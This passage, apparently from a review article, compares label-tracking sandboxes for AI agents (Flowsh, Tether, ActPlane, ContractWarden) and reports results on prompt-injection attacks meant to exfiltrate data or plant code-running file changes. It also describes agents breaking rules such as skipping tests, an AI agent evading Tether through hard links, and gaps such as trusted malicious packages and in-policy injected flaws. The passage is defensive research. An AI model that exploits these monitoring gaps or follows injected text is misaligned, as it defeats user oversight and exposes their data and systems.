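The same rules would interrupt the user over a harmless package that a paper recommended. Label creep could cause further interruptions. If the agent had read a paper and the design document before downloading the remaining papers, its context would already have been labeled untrusted and private, and each download from a new site could have required approval.

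### Approvals per completed task

Kim and colleagues tested Flowsh on Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 command-line tasks, and on 17 knowledge-work tasks they wrote, such as planning a week from chat messages and a calendar. GPT-6.2 Sol attempted each task three times. Each sandbox requested approval whenever it could not guarantee that a call was safe, and an ideal approver accepted every request except those that an attack had influenced.

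The table includes a standard sandbox based on Claude Code's settings, which allows access to common sites such as GitHub. It also includes a simpler label system that does not monitor commands. That system treats the output of every command as untrusted and private, and requires approval before running any command.

| Protection | Knowledge tasks completed | Approvals per completed task | Terminal-Bench tasks completed | Approvals per completed task |
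|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose sandbox | 96.1% | 6.7 | 77.5% | 9.7 |
| Standard sandbox | 76.5% | 5.7 | 64.4% | 10.0 |
| Strict sandbox | 47.1% | 0 | 1.9% | 0 |
| Labels without monitoring | 60.8% | 1.8 | 67.8% | 9.4 |
| Flowsh | 88.2% | 1.2 | 67.8% | 0.4 |

Compared with the loose sandbox, Flowsh reduced approvals per completed task by a factor of 5.8 on knowledge work and 22.5 on Terminal-Bench. The share of tasks completed fell by 7.9 percentage points on knowledge work, which is only four runs out of 51, and by 9.7 points on Terminal-Bench. On Terminal-Bench, 21 runs failed because they needed a program to keep running in the background, and Flowsh stops every program when its command ends. These failures could account for most of the 26-run gap.

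The comparison favours Flowsh in two ways. The loose sandbox asked for approval before every shell command, even one that only read a file, whereas many products run such commands without asking. The researchers also labelled the Terminal-Bench files as trusted and public, so there was no private data to leak and Flowsh had little reason to ask. In the knowledge tasks, which are closer to ordinary office work, Flowsh asked for approval only in tasks that combined untrusted and private data, and these needed about 2.5 approvals each.

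Monitoring also takes time. A shell call took between 0.4 and 1 second with Flowsh, compared with less than 0.1 seconds in the loose sandbox. Whole tasks took 17% to 34% longer.

### Attacks with nobody to approve

The researchers built 19 attacks into the knowledge tasks that involve untrusted data. Eleven were designed to change a protected file that would later run code, and eight were designed to send private data to the attacker. Once the injected text reached the agent's model, the attacker controlled everything the model wrote, so the model's resistance to injection could not affect the result. Nobody was available to approve actions, and Flowsh blocked any that broke the policy.

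| Protection | Successful attacks | Knowledge tasks completed | Terminal-Bench tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose sandbox | 51 of 51 | 94.1% | 77.9% |
| Standard sandbox | 3 of 39 | 76.5% | 64.8% |
| Strict sandbox | 0 of 39 | 47.1% | 2.2% |
| Labels without monitoring | 0 of 32 | 35.3% | 21.3% |
| Flowsh | 0 of 40 | 58.8% | 61.8% |

Three protections stopped every attack, and Flowsh completed the most tasks of the three. The standard sandbox completed more tasks than Flowsh, and only one of the 19 attacks got past it, in all three runs. But the sandbox is probably weaker than this result suggests, because the attacks that stole data sent it to the attacker's own server, which was not on the sandbox's list of permitted addresses. An attacker who used a GitHub account instead might well have succeeded.

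On knowledge work, Flowsh completed all 24 runs that did not combine untrusted and private data, but only 6 of the 27 that did. With the ideal approver, it completed 21 of those 27. An agent working unattended on both private files and strangers' messages would therefore fail often.

When an approver was available, Flowsh's first approval request was about the attack itself in 39 of 45 attack runs, so a real user would have seen few earlier prompts that might tire them.

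### Tracking in the kernel and by file

*ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system that attaches labels to processes, files and network connections inside the kernel. The system can block a forbidden operation or stop the program responsible, but it does not hold back file changes for review.

Zheng and colleagues tested ActPlane on 114 runs in which an agent broke a rule, such as committing code without running the tests. ActPlane detected 77.2% of the violations, while three systems that check tool calls, one of them based on FIDES, detected between 34% and 40%. Those three detected almost none of the violations hidden behind a harmless-looking command. The results are evidence that kernel monitoring covers more of the routes by which an agent can break a rule, but not that it resists attackers, because most of the rules concerned good practice rather than security.

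Tether, the Google DeepMind system behind the three-command example, also runs each command in a temporary copy and applies the changes only if its policy allows them. It tracks files more precisely than Flowsh does. When a command copies a secret from one file to another, Tether marks the new file but not the agent's context, because the model has not read the secret. Flowsh puts the same label on the files and on the output returned to the agent.

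Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded runs from two benchmarks. Tether stopped all 344 attacks whose actions it could track and wrongly blocked 4.7% of 1,590 harmless runs. On the same runs, Claude Code's auto mode stopped 91.6% of the attacks and blocked 9.7% of the harmless ones. Auto mode missed attacks hidden inside scripts. But the researchers had refined Tether's policy using runs from the benchmarks, so Tether may well block more harmless work elsewhere.

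### Wrong labels and mistaken approvals

All these systems depend on the labels they start with. Kim and colleagues labelled the files by hand to suit each knowledge task, and they did not test what happens when a label is wrong. Their settings treat package registries as trusted, but attackers can get malicious packages into registries, as the attacker behind the copied Paperclip skills did with PyPI. If an agent that had read only trusted data installed such a package, the package would count as trusted. The policy allows robust declassification, which lets a trusted command send private data anywhere, so the malware could upload the project without any request for approval. An operator can remove that exception, but the agent would then need approval for more of its legitimate work.

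An unlabeled file gets a default label, which is untrusted and private in the example settings. *ContractWarden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) instead has a person choose which files an agent may read but not send. The kernel then applies this restriction to any program that reads the file and to anything that program writes. The kernel also blocks the program from sending over a connection it opened before reading the file. The system passed all 570 runs of its 19 security tests, but a file that the person forgot to list gets no protection.

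The Flowsh tests used an ideal approver who never made a mistake, but Anthropic's experiment with permission prompts showed that real people do. Flowsh prompts users less often and can name the files and servers involved, which may help, but Kim and colleagues have not tested whether people decide better with this information. A mistake could be serious, because many of the protected files run code outside the sandbox. For example, if a user approves an attacker's change to a shell start-up file, the attacker could run commands with the user's full permissions the next time the user opens a terminal.

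### Imprecise tracking and missing channels

Flowsh's labels are coarse. Flowsh counts a file as read when a command opens it, even if the command uses none of the contents. If a command writes a file and then opens a secret, the file still gets a private label, because Flowsh labels all the changes at the end. It also gives each server a single label, although a site such as GitHub hosts both the user's code and strangers' comments. These simplifications mostly cause unnecessary requests, unless an operator labels a mixed site as trusted.

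Tether has the same difficulty with files. A search of the whole disk opens every file, including secret ones, and file reads of this kind caused 17 of Tether's 74 false alarms.

Flowsh is designed to block channels it cannot monitor. It ends background programs and prevents separate commands from communicating directly, and its proxy does not support UDP, a type of network traffic that some applications need. These restrictions cause some legitimate tasks to fail. Flowsh also relies on the kernel and every program outside the sandbox being trustworthy, since any of them could change a file's label.

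The monitor may have gaps. When Sistla and colleagues had an AI agent try to get past Tether, the agent succeeded in 40% of attempts against an early version, partly because Tether did not account for hard links, which give one file several names. The rate fell to zero after two rounds of repairs. Flowsh handles hard links, but its tests did not include a similar search for weaknesses.

Finally, an attack can stay within the rules. Flowsh lets untrusted commands change most files in the project folder, since a coding agent could do little otherwise. An injection could therefore add a security flaw to the user's program without failing a label check. Sistla and colleagues estimate that 28.2% of the runs in one of their benchmarks and 22.1% in the other would require a person or another model to judge the content itself.
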